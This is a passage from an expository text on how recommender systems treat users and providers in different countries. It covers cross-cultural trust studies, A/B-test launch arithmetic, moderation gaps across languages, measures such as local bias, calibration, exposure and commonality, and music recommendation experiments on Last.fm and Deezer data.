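Berkovsky, Taib and colleagues (2018) provide experimental evidence about presentation, although it concerns trust. For *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Trust in Recommender Systems*, they recruited 462 people in France, Japan, Russia and the US. Participants saw pages with three lists of films and chose the list whose recommender seemed, for example, most competent, most unbiased or most trustworthy overall. The three lists on a page differed in layout, in the explanations next to the films, or in how the films were selected. The researchers told participants to ignore which films the lists contained.

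Some preferences were much the same in all four countries. For overall trust, people preferred films grouped by genre to star ratings or a picture of a human presenter, and highly rated films to a varied or recent selection. A designer could have tested these choices in any one of the countries and reached the same conclusion.

Preferences about explanations varied more. Persuasive explanations mentioned awards or box-office takings, personalised ones named similar films the user had liked, and ratings-based ones gave the film's score and number of votes on the film site IMDb. The table shows which type people trusted most overall, counting only those who chose the same type in at least two of three rounds.

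| Country | Persuasive | Personalised | Ratings-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| Japan | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Russia | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| US | 36% | 28% | 37% |

An American team that tested only in the United States would have found almost no difference between persuasive and ratings-based explanations, and might have chosen either. The choice mattered a good deal in France and Japan, where the difference ran in opposite directions.

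Berkovsky and colleagues linked the differences in stated trust to a published index of national cultures, but a correlation across four countries is weak evidence for any explanation. They had also fixed the recommendation lists in advance, so the experiment could not show an effect on rankings. Distrust could still affect rankings indirectly, because people who distrust a recommender may click less, which would leave the next model with less data about them.

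### Launch decisions

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing a metric, such as viewing time, with that of everyone else. Suppose 90% of a service's users live in A and 10% live elsewhere, and both groups start with the same average viewing time. A new ranking model raises viewing by 1% in A and lowers it by 5% elsewhere. The overall change is:

(0.9 × 1%) − (0.1 × 5%) = 0.4%

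The average rises, so the company launches the change. It would do so whenever more than five sixths of its users lived in A, even if no engineer favoured home users.

Such losses can add up. After ten launches with the same effects, viewing would be about 10% higher in A and 40% lower elsewhere, but the overall average would be about 5% higher. Later launches would raise the average by more than the first, with the tenth raising it by 0.64%, because people elsewhere would be watching less and so would account for less of the total.

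Checking the results for each country would help, but small countries give noisy results. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so if a country has 0.2% of all users, the error in its result is about 22 times as large as in the overall result. A test that can just detect a 0.2% change overall could detect only changes of about 4.5% or more in that country, and would probably miss a 3% loss. Combining all users outside A would bring the detectable change down to about 0.6%, enough to reveal the 5% loss in the example. The combined figure could still hide a country that did badly while others did well.

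This example is partly about market size, since a team in B with the same users and the same rule would launch the same change. The builders' location matters earlier, when the team decides which changes to try. Engineers in A are more likely to notice what annoys viewers in A, so more of their ideas will fix problems there. The figures are hypothetical. Finding out how often such launches happen would require companies' own test results, broken down by country.

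### Filters and reviewers

Platforms use human reviewers and classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a post breaks a rule. Both affect rankings, because when they remove or restrict a post, another takes its place. Suppose that 2% of posts in each language are hateful, that each hateful post attracts twice as much engagement as an ordinary one, and that the same formula allocates places in the feed by engagement in both countries. If moderation catches 80% of hateful posts in country A's language but 20% in country B's, hateful posts will take up about 0.8% of the feed in A and 3.2% in B.

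A weak classifier can also restrict harmless posts. Antipov describes safety labels on X that leave a post visible to its author's followers but keep it out of recommendations to everyone else. If classifiers misapply these labels more often in B's language, authors who write in it will lose exposure without seeing any post disappear.

The reporting system also affects ranking. Suppose X's model predicts that a false rumour has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, which together add 0.15 to its score. If the chance of a report is 0.1%, the report weight subtracts 0.234 and the total falls below zero. If people in B report a tenth as often, perhaps because the reporting form isn't in their language, the score is about 0.13 and the rumour can spread.

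Classifiers also depend on where their training labels come from. People in different countries disagree about what counts as hateful, even when they share a language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people in five English-speaking countries labeled the same 1,580 posts. A filter trained on labels from only one of those countries would apply that country's standard in the other four.

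Documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, contain the best-known figures on how a platform divided its safety work between countries. In October of that year, The New York Times reported that Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the US and 13% to the rest of the world. North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users, so the budget per user was roughly 60 times as large in the US as elsewhere. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. The US was also Facebook's most lucrative advertising market, so the company's location may not be the only reason for the imbalance.

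These figures and the moderator numbers that platforms later published under EU law measure effort. The effect on what people see is inferred, with some support from Tonneau and colleagues' simulation. Audits that record harmful results in under-served languages provide more direct evidence.

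## How uneven treatment is measured, and against what baseline

Suppose local titles make up 5% of the video service's catalogue in country B, 40% of viewing there and 30% of the service's recommendations. The service could truthfully say that local titles' share of recommendations is six times their share of the catalogue, and B's studios could truthfully reply that it is a quarter lower than their share of viewing.

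| Baseline | Local share in the baseline | Local share of recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 5% | 30% | +25 points |
| Consumption | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Both sides calculated correctly, but they disagree about which baseline represents a fair share, so one concludes that the service promotes local content and the other that the service suppresses it.

### Local bias

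The simplest measure uses consumption as the baseline. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* defines it as:

local bias = average over users of (local share of the user's recommendations − local share of the user's history)

The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is −0.10, so local content's share of recommendations is ten percentage points lower than its share of what people watch. Every user has the same weight, however much they watch.

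The two shares in that study are calculated slightly differently, from plays for a listening history and from tracks for a list of recommendations. Someone who plays one local song fifty times and fifty foreign songs once each has a half-local history. A list of ten tracks would need five different local songs to match it, although this listener has shown interest in only one. The result also depends on which source the researchers use to assign artists to countries.

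A more serious problem is that opposite errors cancel out in an average. If one viewer in B watches only local titles, another watches none, and the service sends both a half-and-half mix, the differences are −0.5 and +0.5. These average to a local bias of zero, even though both viewers get a mix that is far from their own.

### Calibration

Calibration avoids this by comparing each user's recommendations with that user's own history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviews 53 papers on the idea, most of which build on a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romance and 30% action. The same method works for countries, by comparing the recommendations users in a country get with what they have watched.

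A common way to measure the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let H(c) be the share of category *c*, such as "local", in the user's history, R(c) its share in the recommendations, and M(c) the average of the two. Then:

divergence = ½ Σ H(c) log₂[H(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ R(c) log₂[R(c) / M(c)]

The sums run over all categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

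For the viewer who watches only local titles, the history is 100% local and 0% foreign, the recommendations are 50% and 50%, and the averages are 75% and 25%:

- History: ½ × log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.208
- Recommendations: ½ × [0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25)] = 0.104

The total is about 0.31. The other viewer's figures are the same but reversed, so the average divergence is also about 0.31, even though local bias is zero.

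Steck used a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is Σ H(c) log[H(c) / R(c)]. It becomes infinite if someone has watched local titles and the list contains none. To prevent this, Steck mixed a little of the history into the recommended shares before comparing them, and 1% is a common amount. The Jensen-Shannon version doesn't need this step.

Errors also cancelled out in the feedback-loop simulation by Lesota and colleagues. After a hundred rounds, a model that recommends tracks similar to those a user already plays had left the average local share of users' histories almost unchanged. But the average divergence between users' original and final histories was 0.12, the highest of the five personalised models. A neural network that cut the average local share by about a fifth had a lower divergence, 0.10. The average share alone would not show how much the first model changed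 individual users' mixes.

Schirmer and colleagues, who study popularity bias, point out that divergence does not show the direction of a difference. It is about 0.008 both for a viewer with a 40% local history and 30% local recommendations and for a viewer with a 30% local history and 40% local recommendations. Researchers therefore need to report a signed measure, such as local bias, next to it. Divergence can also mislead because it does not grow in proportion to the gap. The 50-point gap in the earlier example is five times as large as the 10-point gap here, but its divergence is about forty times as large.

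Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the divergence doesn't capture differences within a category. Lesota and colleagues sorted music into "local", "US" and "other", so if a model replaced all the French music in a German listener's recommendations with Japanese music, the divergence would not change, because both count as "other".

It is also unclear how much miscalibration matters to people. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88% of the studies relied only on existing data. In one experiment they describe, 56 participants generally noticed that some algorithms matched the popularity of the music to their usual listening better than others. In another, the level of popularity bias did not significantly affect satisfaction among 40 Spotify users. Both experiments were small, and neither examined the role of country.

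### Visibility and exposure

B's studios care less about each viewer's mix than about how much attention they get overall. Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues, in *Enabling Cross-continent Provider Fairness in Educational Recommender Systems*, use two measures for this. They studied online courses and grouped them by the teachers' continent, but the formulas work for any group of providers:

- visibility gap = the group's share of all recommendations − its baseline share
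- exposure gap = the group's share of all position weights − its baseline share

The weight of a position is 1 / log₂(position + 1), so first place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. For each user, researchers divide the combined weight of the group's items by the total weight of the list, then average over users.

Suppose every viewer in B gets ten recommendations, three of them local. Visibility is 30% wherever the three appear. If they take the bottom three places, they get 20% of the exposure, and if they take the top three, they get 47%. Moving them from the bottom to the top therefore changes the exposure gap from −20 points to +7, measured against the 40% of viewing that goes to local titles.

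Gómez and colleagues argue that researchers need both measures. A group may have enough visibility but appear only at the bottom of lists, where few people look. It may also get enough exposure from the top place on a few people's lists, while no one else sees its courses.

The weights are an assumption about how far down a list people look. If half the remaining viewers stopped after each title, the bottom three places would get less than 1% of the exposure instead of 20%. A platform could instead base the weights on its own records of how far people scroll.

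In real data too, a group can be under-recommended relative to its share of the catalogue but over-recommended relative to its share of interactions. European teachers offered 19.7% of the courses in the study and received 18.1% of the ratings. One standard algorithm gave them 18.7% of the recommendations, which is one percentage point below their share of courses and 0.6 points above their share of ratings.

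### Gaps in accuracy

Accuracy needs its own measure. In tests that hide some of a user's choices, such as those on Amazon's stores, researchers often calculate the score nDCG:

nDCG = sum of the position weights of the hidden items that appear in the list / highest sum possible

The position weights are the same as those for exposure. If researchers hide two films and the model ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.88. The accuracy gap between two countries is then:

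accuracy gap = average nDCG of users in A − average nDCG of users in B

The baseline here is equally good service for both countries. A gap does not by itself show that the system is at fault, since viewing is easier to predict in a country where most people watch the same few hits. It would help to compare the model with a simple method, such as recommending each country's most popular titles. If the model beats the simple method by much more in A than in B, users in B benefit less from it.

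The accuracy gap also depends on which users researchers include. Neophytou and colleagues removed the Last.fm users who had listened to 40 or fewer artists, who made up about a tenth of all users. Their finding that accuracy was higher for countries with more users therefore applies to people with some history on the site, and the gap could be different for newcomers.

They also found that how much people listened predicted recommendation accuracy better than their country did. Neophytou and colleagues note that poor recommendations may cause people to use a service less. If so, comparing only people who use the service equally would leave out part of the harm that researchers are trying to measure.

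### Changing only the country

Another approach is to keep everything about a user the same except the country or language, and see how the recommendations change. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, did this with language models. They gave a model a catalogue of 500 items and asked it to choose and rank 20, either for a user with one stated attribute or for a "neutral" user with none. Their simplest measure is:

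change = 1 − (number of items in both lists / number of items in either list)

If two lists of ten have six titles in common, they contain 14 different titles between them, so the change is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57.

This ignores order, so Andre and colleagues also use a version that gives more weight to items near the top. For lists of *k* items, where *r* is an item's rank in the list for the user with the stated attribute, the formula is:

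change = 1 − Σ 2(*k* − *r* + 1) / [*k*(*k* + 1)], adding up only the items that appear in both lists

The change is 0.18 if the six shared titles are in the top six places of that list and 0.62 if they are in the bottom six. A third version compares the order of pairs of items in the two lists.

Changing only the stated country shows more directly than the other approaches that it affects the recommendations. But the model's answers also vary by chance, so researchers need to know how much two lists for the same user differ with the country unchanged. Andre and colleagues averaged their results over five runs.

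A change is not necessarily unfair. A viewer in B may be glad that the system leaves out films without subtitles in B's language. Conversely, as Andre and colleagues note, a score of zero may mean only that the model doesn't personalise its recommendations.

The neutral list used as a baseline may not be neutral. If a model assumes that everyone lives in A unless told otherwise, stating that a user lives in A will change almost nothing. Users in B will have a high score because their list differs more from the baseline, which could look like special treatment for B when the problem is the model's default to A. Comparing the lists for A and B with each other avoids this misreading.

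### What each baseline assumes

Using the catalogue as the baseline assumes that every title deserves the same chance. A studio that makes twice as many films then deserves twice the attention, regardless of whether users like them. A system can meet this standard by ignoring its users' preferences. In Gómez and colleagues' study, random recommendations matched each continent's share of courses almost perfectly but were the least accurate. This baseline also treats the company's licensing decisions as neutral. A service that buys very few films from B sets itself a very low target for recommending them.

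Using past consumption as the baseline assumes that users should get more of what they have chosen before and that providers deserve attention in proportion to their existing audience. The second assumption implies that a new studio with no audience deserves no recommendations, though it seems reasonable for established studios.

A third option is to set a target deliberately. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a proposal in which experts choose a target mix for the whole system, and the system balances that mix against each user's history. This target doesn't depend on the company's past licensing or ranking. However, it assumes that someone has the authority to decide what people in B ought to see, and experts in A could bring in their own assumptions about B.

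### Why past consumption is a doubtful baseline

The feedback loop makes past viewing doubtful evidence of what people want, and it can also hide a growing skew. Suppose viewers in B would choose local titles 40% of the time if they picked for themselves. They pick half of what they watch and take the other half from recommendations, in whatever mix the service offers. Each year, the local share of recommendations is ten percentage points lower than the local share of what they watched the year before.

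In the first year, 30% of recommendations are local, so the local share of viewing falls to 35%, halfway between the 40% viewers would choose on their own and the 30% they are recommended. In the second year, 25% of recommendations are local and the local share of viewing falls to 32.5%. Eventually, recommendations settle at 20% local and viewing at 30%. Local bias is −0.10 every year, so it doesn't show that the gap between the recommendations and what viewers would choose on their own has doubled, from 10 percentage points to 20.

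The same problem occurs in Lesota and colleagues' simulation. Local music made up about 18% of users' original listening. After a hundred rounds with the neural network, it made up about 11% of recommendations and 14.5% of users' histories. The recommendations were about 7 percentage points below the original histories but less than 4 below the final ones, so a researcher who had only the final histories would see about half of the shift. Lesota and colleagues avoided this by comparing everything with the original data.

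Studies that use real records usually have the same difficulty. The histories in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* include both songs people chose and songs the service recommended, and the researchers suggest training models only on the chosen songs. Searches and other independent choices would also make a better baseline, though still an imperfect one, because people can only search for titles they have heard of and play what the service offers.

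The system may have influenced older records less, but people's tastes change. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach mention methods that give recent choices more weight for this reason. If the system's influence has grown over time, though, these methods also give more weight to the choices the system has affected most. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also warn that calibration can keep recommendations narrow for people with narrow histories. Someone in B who watched only foreign films because the service had no local ones would keep getting recommendations for foreign films after the local ones arrived.

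### Commonality

Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, proposed a way to test whether a whole population gets to know the same works, which none of the measures above shows. They took the idea from public service broadcasting, which aims to give everyone in a society some shared and varied cultural experience. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) developed it further in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*. Human editors choose categories of works that they think people should encounter, such as West African films or films by women. Commonality is the probability that *every* user becomes familiar with a category.

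The calculation has two steps:

- familiarity of one user = Σ (probability that the user stops at position *k*) × (share of the category's items in the first *k* positions)
- commonality = the product of all users' familiarity

The probability of stopping at position *k* is (1 − γ)γ^(*k*−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the user's patience. A higher γ means the user looks further down the list.

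Multiplying instead of averaging makes a big difference. Suppose that editors in B choose 20 local films, that each of the two viewers from the earlier example gets ten recommendations and reads all ten, and that every local film recommended is on the editors' list.

| | Viewer who watches only local titles | Viewer who watches none | Average familiarity | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half lists | 5 of 20 films | 5 of 20 films | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
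| Lists that match each history | 10 of 20 films | 0 of 20 films | 0.25 | 0 |

The half-and-half lists diverge from the viewers' histories by 0.31 but give both viewers some of the chosen films. The matched lists have zero divergence, but they never show one of the viewers any of those films. Which system is better depends on whether recommendations should only follow each person's past choices or also give people something in common.

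Commonality sometimes conflicts with accuracy. In 2022, Ferraro and colleagues compared about twenty algorithms on film ratings and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower commonality, with a rank correlation of −0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the 2023 study, which combined the categories differently, the correlation was −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music. Mixing works from the chosen categories into personalised lists raised commonality while accuracy declined gradually.

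In the 2023 study, the measure ranked the algorithms in a fairly similar order to two existing measures of variety and novelty, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.85. Ferraro and colleagues argue that the difference still matters because the existing measures average over users, so a very varied list for one person can offset a narrow one for another.

Commonality is the product of all users' familiarity scores, so one user with zero familiarity reduces it to zero, and it shrinks as the number of users grows. If 100 users each have a familiarity of 0.25, commonality has sixty zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Ferraro and colleagues therefore work with logarithms. To compare countries of different sizes, one would also need to take the geometric mean, which here is 0.25 for any number of users.

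A list of 20 films can include at most 2% of a category of 1,000, so editors who want a useful score have to choose a fairly small set of works. The measure also assumes that everyone starts with the same knowledge of the category and sees only one list. In B, where many viewers already know the local classics, it would understate how familiar people are with them.

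## Experiments on music listening records

Three studies of music recommendation build on one another. The first appeared in 2022, and a replication on different data and a simulation of long-term effects followed in 2024. All three are offline experiments, in which researchers train models on stored records and examine the recommendations without showing them to listeners. Their results partly conflict, and the reasons help readers judge how far to trust any single measurement of local bias.

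### Last.fm listeners in twenty countries

In *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (2022), Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues asked whether common recommendation models push listeners towards American music. They used LFM-2b, a collection of about two billion plays from Last.fm, a site where people log what they hear on any service. The researchers kept the years 2018 and 2019 and dropped tracks that a user had played only once, since these are often songs that a service started and the listener skipped. They also removed users and artists whose country they didn't know. This excludes many listeners, since 65,136 of the collection's 120,332 users have no recorded country, according to *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025).

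This left 12,875 users and about 637,000 tracks. The detailed analysis covers the 20 countries with at least 100 users and 1,000 tracks. American users produced only 14% of the listening records, but American artists received 45% of them. American music was popular in all 20 countries, making up about 40% of listening on average. Unlike the users in country A in the two-film example, Americans therefore did not outvote everyone else.

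The researchers compared two models. ItemKNN, the older one, treats two tracks as similar if the same people listen to both, and recommends the tracks most similar to those a user already plays. NeuMF learns a vector for each user and each track, and uses a neural network to turn each user-track pair of vectors into a score. The researchers trained both models on three random samples of about 100,000 tracks each, then compared each user's top ten recommendations with what people in the user's country had played.

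In every country except the US, NeuMF recommended a larger share of American music and a smaller share of domestic music than people had listened to. In Germany, about half of its recommendations were American, compared with about 40% of listening. ItemKNN's share of American music was, on average, close to the share in people's listening. In Finland, Italy, Japan and Turkey, it recommended considerably more domestic music and less American music than people had listened to. Both models learned from the same records, so the prominence of American music in the data did not by itself determine what they recommended.

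Part of the measured gap may come from the method. Lesota and colleagues added up all the listening in a country, so heavy listeners counted for more, but each user received ten recommendations, so all users counted equally in the recommendations. If heavy listeners in Germany play a larger share of domestic music than light listeners do, a model could match every user's mix of domestic and foreign music and still appear to recommend too little domestic music. The two later studies avoid this by averaging over users.

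The samples also included only tracks with at least five interactions. This rule is common because models learn little from rarer tracks, but it means a song from a small local scene with four listeners on Last.fm could never be recommended.

### The same models on Deezer

Lesota and colleagues warned that Last.fm users are probably more interested in global culture than most listeners. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Kristina Matrosova and colleagues tested whether the findings held for customers of Deezer, a French streaming service. They randomly sampled 10,000 users each from France, Germany and Brazil, with about four million streams from March 2019. Their Last.fm comparison sample had 254 users from France, 805 from Germany and 1,064 from Brazil.

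The two audiences listened to very different music. Local music's share of listening was two and a half times as high among Brazilians on Deezer as among Brazilians on Last.fm. Among French users of Last.fm, only one of the ten most played tracks was by a French artist, and most of the others were older British songs by groups such as Portishead and Radiohead. On Deezer, seven of the ten were by French artists, most of them rappers, and nearly all were recent.

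Matrosova and colleagues first repeated the original experiment on the Last.fm data and got similar results. NeuMF recommended less local music than users had played in all three countries. ItemKNN recommended more than users had played in Germany and Brazil and slightly less in France. They then ran the same models on the Deezer data, with the same source of country labels and lists of ten tracks. On this data, both models recommended more local music than users had played in all three countries.

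This reversal rules out a general claim that NeuMF works against local music, but it doesn't show that NeuMF is safe for local music. The Deezer sample contained no Americans, had equal numbers of users from each country and covered a single month, so several things changed along with the audience. The researchers also trained public models themselves rather than testing the system that Deezer runs.

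The results also depended on how many tracks were recommended. The original study looked only at the top ten, while Matrosova and colleagues tried list lengths from 10 to 100 in steps of five. In one of their tests on Last.fm data, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 tracks and too much in lists of 50 or more.

Local bias can change sign with the length of the recommendation list. Suppose local music makes up 20% of a listener's history, and the model puts one local track in the first ten recommendations and thirty in the first hundred. Local bias is −0.10 for the short list and +0.10 for the long one. Both figures are correct, but the short list resembles a row on the home screen, while the long one resembles an afternoon of automatic playback.

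Results can also vary by chance between training runs. NeuMF starts from random numbers, and each run uses a different random split of the data, so Matrosova and colleagues trained every model 20 times. When NeuMF learned only from French data, its ten-track lists for French Last.fm users included too much local music in some runs and too little in others, so a single run could have shown either result.

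### Training on one country alone

Matrosova and colleagues also compared models trained on all users with models trained on a single country's users. On Last.fm data, with ten-track lists, NeuMF recommended too little local music in Germany when trained on all users and too much when trained only on German users, as one would expect from removing the foreign listeners. But in Brazil, ItemKNN changed in the opposite direction, from too much local music to too little.

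ItemKNN's similarity formula offers a possible explanation for the Brazilian result. For simple records of who played what, it is:

similarity of two tracks = people who play both / √(listeners of the first × listeners of the second)

Suppose a Brazilian song has 100 listeners, all in Brazil. Forty of them also play a second Brazilian song, which has 100 listeners as well. Fifty of them play an American hit, which has 100 listeners in Brazil and 800 elsewhere.

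| Similarity to the first Brazilian song | All countries | Brazil only |
|---|---|---|
| Second Brazilian song | 40 / √(100 × 100) = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| American hit | 50 / √(100 × 900) = 0.17 | 50 / √(100 × 100) = 0.50 |

In the pooled data, the hit's many listeners abroad lower its score, so ItemKNN ranks the Brazilian song higher. When those listeners are removed, the hit ranks first. The assumption that Brazilian songs have few listeners abroad roughly holds on Last.fm, where Lesota and colleagues found that about 80% of the listening to Brazilian artists came from Brazil. Pooled training can therefore protect local music in one kind of model while harming it in another.

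On Deezer, too, training on a single country's data changed the size and direction of local bias. None of the three music studies tested the compromise of pooling the data and giving the model each user's country. In Bhargav and colleagues' shopping tests, that approach improved accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons.

The choice of partner country mattered in the Amazon trials, and *Data Optimisation for a Deep Learning Recommender System* (2021) tested whether similar buying behaviour is a good basis for choosing one. A model trained on the more similar market was more accurate in two of three comparisons and slightly less accurate in the third.

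### Deciding where an artist is from

All these results depend on identifying local music, which proved harder than training the models. Matrosova and colleagues compared three sources of labels. Deezer records both an artist's country of origin and the main country where the artist is active. MusicBrainz, a volunteer-run public music encyclopedia, gives the area an artist is primarily identified with, which is often but not always the place of birth or formation.

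| Users in | Source of label | Streams with a label | Local share of labelled streams | Local share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Deezer, activity | 76% | 50% | 38% |
| France | Deezer, origin | 75% | 34% | 26% |
| France | MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 29% |
| Germany | Deezer, activity | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Germany | Deezer, origin | 62% | 30% | 18% |
| Germany | MusicBrainz | 69% | 33% | 23% |
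| Brazil | Deezer, activity | 41% | 48% | 19% |
| Brazil | Deezer, origin | 36% | 37% | 13% |
| Brazil | MusicBrainz | 38% | 38% | 14% |

French users thus devoted 34% or 50% of their labelled listening to French artists, depending on whether "French" means where an artist comes from or where the artist works. Missing labels are just as much of a problem. The last column counts every unlabelled stream as foreign, which makes Brazilians appear to listen to local artists least of the three groups, but 59% of their streams have no activity label. Their local share could be anywhere from 19%, if all of those streams were by foreign artists, to 78%, if all were by Brazilian artists. For France, the same range is 38% to 62%.

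The original study dropped unlabelled artists. With MusicBrainz labels, that rule would discard 62% of the Brazilian streams on Deezer. The discarded streams are probably not a random sample, because MusicBrainz volunteers tend to document the artists and styles they know. Matrosova and colleagues note that MusicBrainz listed no genre for the rapper Jul, one of the most streamed artists in France. Labels can also be wrong. In their list of popular tracks, which takes its countries from MusicBrainz, the Norwegian band a-ha is labelled as Dutch.

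In Germany, NeuMF recommended too little local music when artists were labeled by country of activity, but too much when they were labeled by country of origin. This could happen if people there listen to many artists who moved to Germany from elsewhere. Suppose 30% of German listening goes to artists from Germany and 10% to artists who settled there. If 33% of a model's recommendations go to the first group and 4% to the second, its local bias is +0.03 by origin, which counts only the first group as local, and −0.03 by activity, which counts both.

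Country labels also don't reflect the language of a track. The ten most played tracks among French Deezer users included one by the Belgian singer Angèle, who sings in French, and English-language tracks by the French producers David Guetta and DJ Snake. If tracks were labeled by language instead, Angèle's would be local and the other two artists' would be foreign, but instrumental music could not be labeled.

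Brazil had the largest bias *towards* local music on Deezer with nearly every choice of labels, model and list length. Matrosova and colleagues suspect that this is because many Brazilian users listen almost exclusively to local music, though they did not test it. They recommend giving better labels priority over tests of more models. Until better labels exist, a result that holds with several sources of labels deserves far more confidence than one that relies on a single source.

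### A hundred rounds of feedback

In Lesota and colleagues' *Oh, Behave!* simulation, each user accepted one of ten recommended tracks per round. The simulation used records of 11,776 Last.fm users and about 100,000 tracks, again with labels from MusicBrainz. The first track on each list had a 15% chance of being accepted, and the tenth had a 6% chance. Users began with an average of 194 tracks each, so after a hundred rounds accepted recommendations made up about a third of a typical history.

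The simulation covered six models, including ItemKNN and NeuMF. Pop, a baseline, recommends the most popular tracks a user hasn't heard. BPR learns vectors by comparing pairs of tracks, MultiVAE compresses each user's history and then predicts what belongs in it, and LightGCN uses the network of links between users and tracks. The table lists the models in order of accuracy. The two middle columns compare recommendations in the last round with users' original histories.

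| Model | Accuracy in round 1 (nDCG) | Change in local share | Change in US share | Divergence of final from original histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 0.03 | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.13 |
| NeuMF | 0.08 | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.10 |
| MultiVAE | 0.12 | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.09 |
| BPR | 0.13 | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.08 |
| LightGCN | 0.14 | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.08 |
| ItemKNN | 0.26 | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.12 |

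The changes are relative, so NeuMF's −39.7% is the fall from about 18% to about 11% mentioned earlier, not a fall of 40 percentage points.

The more accurate the model, the smaller the loss of local music. A likely reason is that a model that has learned little about individual taste recommends tracks that are popular with everyone, and in most countries those are foreign. NeuMF was the least accurate personalised model, and its results were much like those of Pop. The 2022 finding may therefore have more to do with a poorly fitted model than with neural networks in general. This conclusion rests on only six models with default settings, but it can be tested. If it is right, tuning NeuMF to be more accurate should reduce the loss of local music.

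The averages also understate how much the local share changed outside the United States. American music counts as local for American users, who made up 13% of the users. If about 60% of their listening was domestic, as in the 2022 study, they account for nearly half of the average local share of 18%. Their local share hardly changed, which keeps the average up. In users' final histories, NeuMF reduced the local share by 19.5% overall, but by more than 23% in every country listed separately except the US and the UK.

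| Country | Users | NeuMF: change in local share | NeuMF: divergence | ItemKNN: change in local share | ItemKNN: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1,582 | −3.3% | 0.058 | −1.5% | 0.084 |
| Brazil | 1,064 | −29.5% | 0.099 | +7.2% | 0.134 |
| Poland | 1,040 | −46.7% | 0.121 | +28.5% | 0.155 |
| Finland | 420 | −35.0% | 0.126 | +16.0% | 0.152 |
| Netherlands | 375 | −37.3% | 0.074 | −19.6% | 0.094 |
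| Italy | 222 | −56.6% | 0.135 | +49.6% | 0.174 |
| Norway | 208 | −39.9% | 0.087 | −1.7% | 0.127 |
| Japan | 101 | −66.5% | 0.179 | +18.7% | 0.166 |

These figures compare users' histories before and after the simulation. ItemKNN had the worst country calibration of the five personalised models, but the average local share barely changed because some of its errors offset each other between countries. The local share rose in Poland and Italy and fell in the Netherlands. The individual figures are uncertain, since only the changes in Poland and the UK were statistically significant for ItemKNN.

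Errors also offset each other within countries. In Norway, the local share of histories fell by only 1.7% and the American share rose by 1.5%, but the divergence was 0.127, well above NeuMF's, so the shares for individual Norwegians must have moved in different directions. This would follow from how ItemKNN works. Someone who plays mostly Norwegian songs gets similar tracks, nearly all of them Norwegian, while someone who plays only a few Norwegian songs gets almost none. Each listener's leaning becomes stronger, but the average barely changes.

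At the same time, ItemKNN best preserved the mix of popular and obscure music in users' histories. Engineers who correct for popularity bias therefore can't assume that they have also corrected the mix of countries.

Which countries lost most depends on the measure. Under NeuMF, Japan, Italy, Russia and Poland lost the largest part of their local share. Measured by divergence, most of the models gave their worst results for users in those four countries and Finland. Lesota and colleagues conclude that users in countries with less data are more likely to get recommendations that don't match what they originally played. Their figures fit this only loosely. Finland had more tracks than most of the countries in the analysis, while the Netherlands had fewer tracks than Japan but one of the lowest divergences.

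Dutch users played little domestic music to begin with, so NeuMF could remove 37% of it without changing their overall mix very much. The Dutch divergence figure therefore describes the effect on an average listener well, but the 37% loss would matter more to a Dutch musician.

All the models except LightGCN were already off target for local music in the first round. Feedback then moved NeuMF and MultiVAE further away, but it may have been correcting the skew in BPR and ItemKNN, which seemed to be returning towards the original level by the end.

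### A country's own mainstream as a test of accuracy

Local share doesn't measure whether listeners like what they get. Bauer and Schedl (2019), in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, examined accuracy instead. They asked whether a model predicts people's listening better when it accounts for how close they are to the mainstream, and whether it matters if that mainstream is that of the world or of their own country.

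They again used Last.fm records from about 53,000 users in 47 countries. Popular taste in the US, the UK and the Netherlands was close to the global pattern. Finland, Brazil and Russia each had a mainstream of their own alongside the global one, and Japan, China and Indonesia followed the global pattern with many exceptions. An automatic grouping of countries by listening habits put the English-speaking countries in one group and the Spanish-speaking countries of South America in another, with Brazil on its own. Shared language, or the history that goes with it, evidently shapes what people play, so it is a serious alternative to the home-country explanation in music.

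Bauer and Schedl tested accuracy only in the 13 countries with at least 1,000 users. They divided users into three groups by their closeness to the mainstream and trained models on each group separately. The models predicted how much each person played each artist, and a lower error means a more accurate prediction.

| How the researchers grouped users | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 218.14 |
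| By closeness to the global mainstream | 25.64 |
| By closeness to the country's mainstream | 25.72 |

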